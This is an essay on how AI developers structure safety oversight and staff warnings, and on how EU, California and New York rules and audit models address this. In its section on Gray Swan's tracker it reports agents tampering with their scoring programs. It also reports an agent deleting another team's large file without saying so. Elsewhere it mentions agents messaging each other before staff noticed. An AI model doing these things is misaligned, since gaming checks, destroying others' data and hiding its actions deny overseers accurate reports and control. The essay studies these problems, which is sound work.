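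Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. His point bears on reporting lines because a human reviewer has a manager outside the product team. When a questionnaire replaces the reviewer, the people who want to launch the product also supply the evidence about its risks. But a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of minor changes has little attention left for a dangerous one. The reform makes sense if the software reliably sends the dangerous change to a person, and NPR's documents could not show whether it would.

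Those reviews mostly concerned ordinary products. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced a 2025 framework, sets out a separate procedure for the company's most capable models. It covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems. Specialists first test a model without safeguards. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then assign it a risk level, which determines the protection it needs. After staff add the safeguards and assess the remaining risk, one of the two can ask for more tests, demand changes or approve the release. A later passage requires the chief AI officer's approval, so the director can probably delay a model but not release one if the chief AI officer objects.

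Meta's director of alignment and risk works for the chief AI officer, who must also provide the director with enough staff, money and computing power. That officer, Alexandr Wang, runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Meta's Muse Spark model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). The director therefore heads an embedded unit. Wang controls the director's resources, and presumably pay and promotion, and is also responsible for producing the models that the director assesses.

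The advantage of this arrangement is that a warning passes through very few people, and whoever receives it can change the training the same day. But if the director wants more caution than Wang does, nobody between them and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has a duty to settle the disagreement. Investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident objected to much the same arrangement at NASA, where the shuttle programme's managers paid for the safety work that checked them.

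Meta also has an internal governance function that periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and its board oversees compliance. The company is developing a protocol for employees to report, anonymously if they wish, that it has broken the framework or created a serious danger to the public. Every report will go to the internal governance function, but also to the director and the chief AI officer, so those two would receive even a complaint that they had approved a dangerous model.

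### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. It began selling shares to the public in June and raised about $75 billion, partly to pay for more AI computing, according to Fortune (2026).

By then xAI had lost much of its safety staff. In January CNN reported that three members of an already small safety team had left within weeks: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. The following month an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. That remark is weak evidence on its own, but the three departures are documented. It is unclear whether any of the three had given a warning that managers rejected.

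The departures coincided with a public failure. In late December and early January, users got Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of minors. CNN's sources said Elon Musk, who runs both companies, had long been unhappy with restrictions on what Grok could produce. In mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and California's attorney general had opened an investigation, xAI stopped the tool from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Government action and public anger explain that decision much better than anything the safety team did.

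xAI has published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies. In the August 2025 version, xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks but did not say who could stop a release. One condition for releasing a model was that it should lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A threshold that permits lying in 49 percent of cases would give a worried tester little to cite.

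A company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, so its filings can reveal things its safety framework leaves out. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share sale, shows that Musk controls the board. It warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks, including exploitative images and deceptive output. SpaceX also discloses that it faces investigations and class actions over sexualised images and has already lost access to some markets. It evidently understood these dangers and still offered both modes. Warning investors about what could hurt the company is a different task from deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell.

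Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group objected that SpaceX's IPO filing did not mention the departure of most of xAI's co-founders, or Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Several AI safety groups wrote a separate letter to investors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-wrote that letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board". Hedley's organisation campaigns for stricter standards, but its complaint about xAI fits what is known of the departures.

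It remains unclear who at xAI now assesses severe risks, whom they report to, and whether anyone except Musk can stop a model. If Musk alone decides, the reporting line might be very short, but an employee whose warning he rejected would have nowhere to take it, because he also controls the board.

### What a cheating test can say about structure

Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker seems to offer a convenient way to judge each company's safety structure by how its models behave, without studying organisation charts. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario,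 an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
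| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on the same tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, even though Google DeepMind has two safety councils and a forum that approves releases, so xAI's loss of safety staff may not explain Grok's result.

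The difference between Google's best and worst models in the table is almost 55 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's model and Grok. This is too large to be explained by chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points even if only the 25 scenarios counted as independent observations. There is no sign that Google changed its safety structure a great deal between the two models, so something else probably produced most of the difference. The most likely causes are the training methods and the size of the models. Neon also belongs to a newer generation, and Google may have learned how to train models not to cheat.

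The result has several possible explanations. Testers may never have measured this kind of cheating in 3.8 Flash. They may have measured it and told the Launch Review forum, which accepted it because a model that cheats on office tasks isn't necessarily dangerous. Or the forum may have been warned, approved 3.8 Flash anyway, and then insisted on better behaviour from its successors, in which case the warning affected only later models. Only internal records could show which explanation is true.

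Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI leads Gray Swan's table. That is a reason to treat the table with some care, although it doesn't affect the comparison between Google's models.

### The European code

If results do not reveal a company's structure, lawmakers can require the company to disclose it, or they can prescribe one. The European Union has gone furthest towards prescribing one. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

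Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts and describes a model arrangement for each. The last column applies each arrangement to Tarn, the imaginary battery maker.

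| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement | At Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | The head of the home-storage division |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | The head of risk at headquarters |
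| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone equivalent, with outside assessors where appropriate | An auditor who checks whether the fire tests were sound and tells the board |

Ownership means that the people who create a risk have to manage it and deal with any accident. Support and monitoring means helping them do so and keeping watch on them. The code's main contribution is to give these two duties to different people, so that Tarn's division head cannot also judge whether the division has been careful enough. A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement counts as meeting this part of the code. Others may assign the duties differently if their arrangement suits their size and structure.

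The separation would be awkward for several developers. An executive responsible for both research and safety, such as OpenAI's Mia Glaese, could own a risk but could not also be its independent monitor. Meta's director of alignment and risk would not qualify either, because the director's boss runs research. But Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but can choose how to show that it does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here.

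The code also asks signatories to give risk staff enough independence and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, but it does not directly regulate who sets a risk officer's pay. Signatories send their full frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. The regulator may therefore already know who sits on Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, even though its membership is not public.

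### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out.

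The law does not specify what those practices should be or how detailed a description must be. Google DeepMind added its one-paragraph governance section in the first version of its framework released after the law took effect, possibly because of the law. If one paragraph is enough to comply, outsiders will learn very little about reporting lines from the required descriptions.

SB 53 is much more demanding about warnings from staff. A large developer must give employees who assess or manage the gravest risks an anonymous way to report that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public or breaking the law. It must tell the person who made the report each month what it is doing about it. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The law also forbids retaliation.

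This gives individual employees a line to the board, and Rocha at NASA had nothing like it. At Meta, directors must learn of a complaint even if the chief AI officer would rather deal with it quietly. But the line covers only warnings of catastrophic danger, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone at xAI who was worried about sexualised images could not have used it on that ground. It also excludes engineers whose jobs don't include assessing or managing these risks. The law does not require directors to act on what they read.

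The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. This is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue at which these rules apply to a company, so the law probably depends more on embarrassment than on fines.

New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to put named senior staff in charge of complying with their own safety rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act seems to have no counterpart to California's quarterly reports to directors.

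SpaceX's share-sale document lists the European act and both state laws as business risks because such rules could delay or halt new products. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the two state laws could still change.

None of these laws requires a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a board committee, as the Federal Reserve does for large American banks. The European code's model arrangement comes closest, but it may not achieve much by itself, since requiring risk committees had no clear effect on risk at American banks.

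### Three lines of defence

Much of the European code's division of duties follows a model that banks and insurers have used for decades. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how AI developers could adopt it. The first line is the managers of research and products, who are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who advise and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

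Schuett argues that the model would help developers find risks that no one is covering, make existing precautions more effective, and give directors a better view of what managers are doing. OpenAI might have benefited from the first of these. Agents in separate tests there exchanged messages for weeks before staff understood what this meant, and each team may have assumed that the other was watching.

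In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett focuses on the third line. An internal auditor is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. At an AI developer, the audit team would check whether the tests could have found a danger, whether the safety team had enough time, and whether the summary given to directors matched the results. It would not decide whether the model is dangerous. Schuett also suggests that employees could bring concerns to the auditors. The obvious question for such an auditor to ask Columbia's managers would have been why engineers were relying on a model tested only on much smaller debris.

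The most obvious objection to audits is the resources they require. Auditors need salaries, computing power and the time of the scarce specialists they question. They also have to see secret results, which increases the number of people who could leak them. The money is hardly decisive for a company with revenue above $500 million. Time matters more, because if a developer releases a model every few weeks, a model may be obsolete before its audit is finished. Auditing the testing procedure once or twice a year, instead of every release, would avoid much of this.

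The objection that audits become box-ticking is harder to answer. Auditors can easily confirm that someone wrote a report, held a meeting and signed a form, but nobody yet knows which tests would be enough for AI. An audit could certify a worthless procedure and make directors more confident in it, much as Dobbin and his colleagues suspected that appointing a risk officer made other bank managers relax. Banks also had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis. Schuett claims only that developers should start with established practice, even though it may not be enough. There is no direct evidence that internal audit has changed a decision at an AI company.

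Meta describes its own system as "lines of defense". Its periodic internal review resembles a third line, but it counts as one only if the reviewers can take a disagreement with the chief AI officer straight to the board. It would also be useful for SB 53 frameworks to disclose whether reviewers can do this.

### Ratings of the developers

Two organisations that try to grade developers' precautions published results in July 2025. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses how well companies manage risk, and governance counts for a quarter of the score. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies in several areas, including governance and accountability.

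| Developer | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− |
| xAI | 18% | D |

SaferAI rated all five companies weak. Its ranking matches the institute's at the top and bottom but differs on Meta and Google DeepMind, which suggests that the order in the middle depends on what each organisation chose to count. In its December 2025 edition, the institute raised OpenAI to C+ and Google DeepMind to C, and again gave no company a grade above C+.

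Both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer can raise its score by describing its structure more fully without changing who controls anyone's pay or who can stop a release. The ratings are also out of date, because Meta has since rewritten its framework, Google DeepMind has revised its own, and SpaceX has absorbed xAI. OpenAI has also combined safety and research under one vice president. Graders who value independence would probably mark it down for that, but its newest model cheated less than any other in Gray Swan's test.
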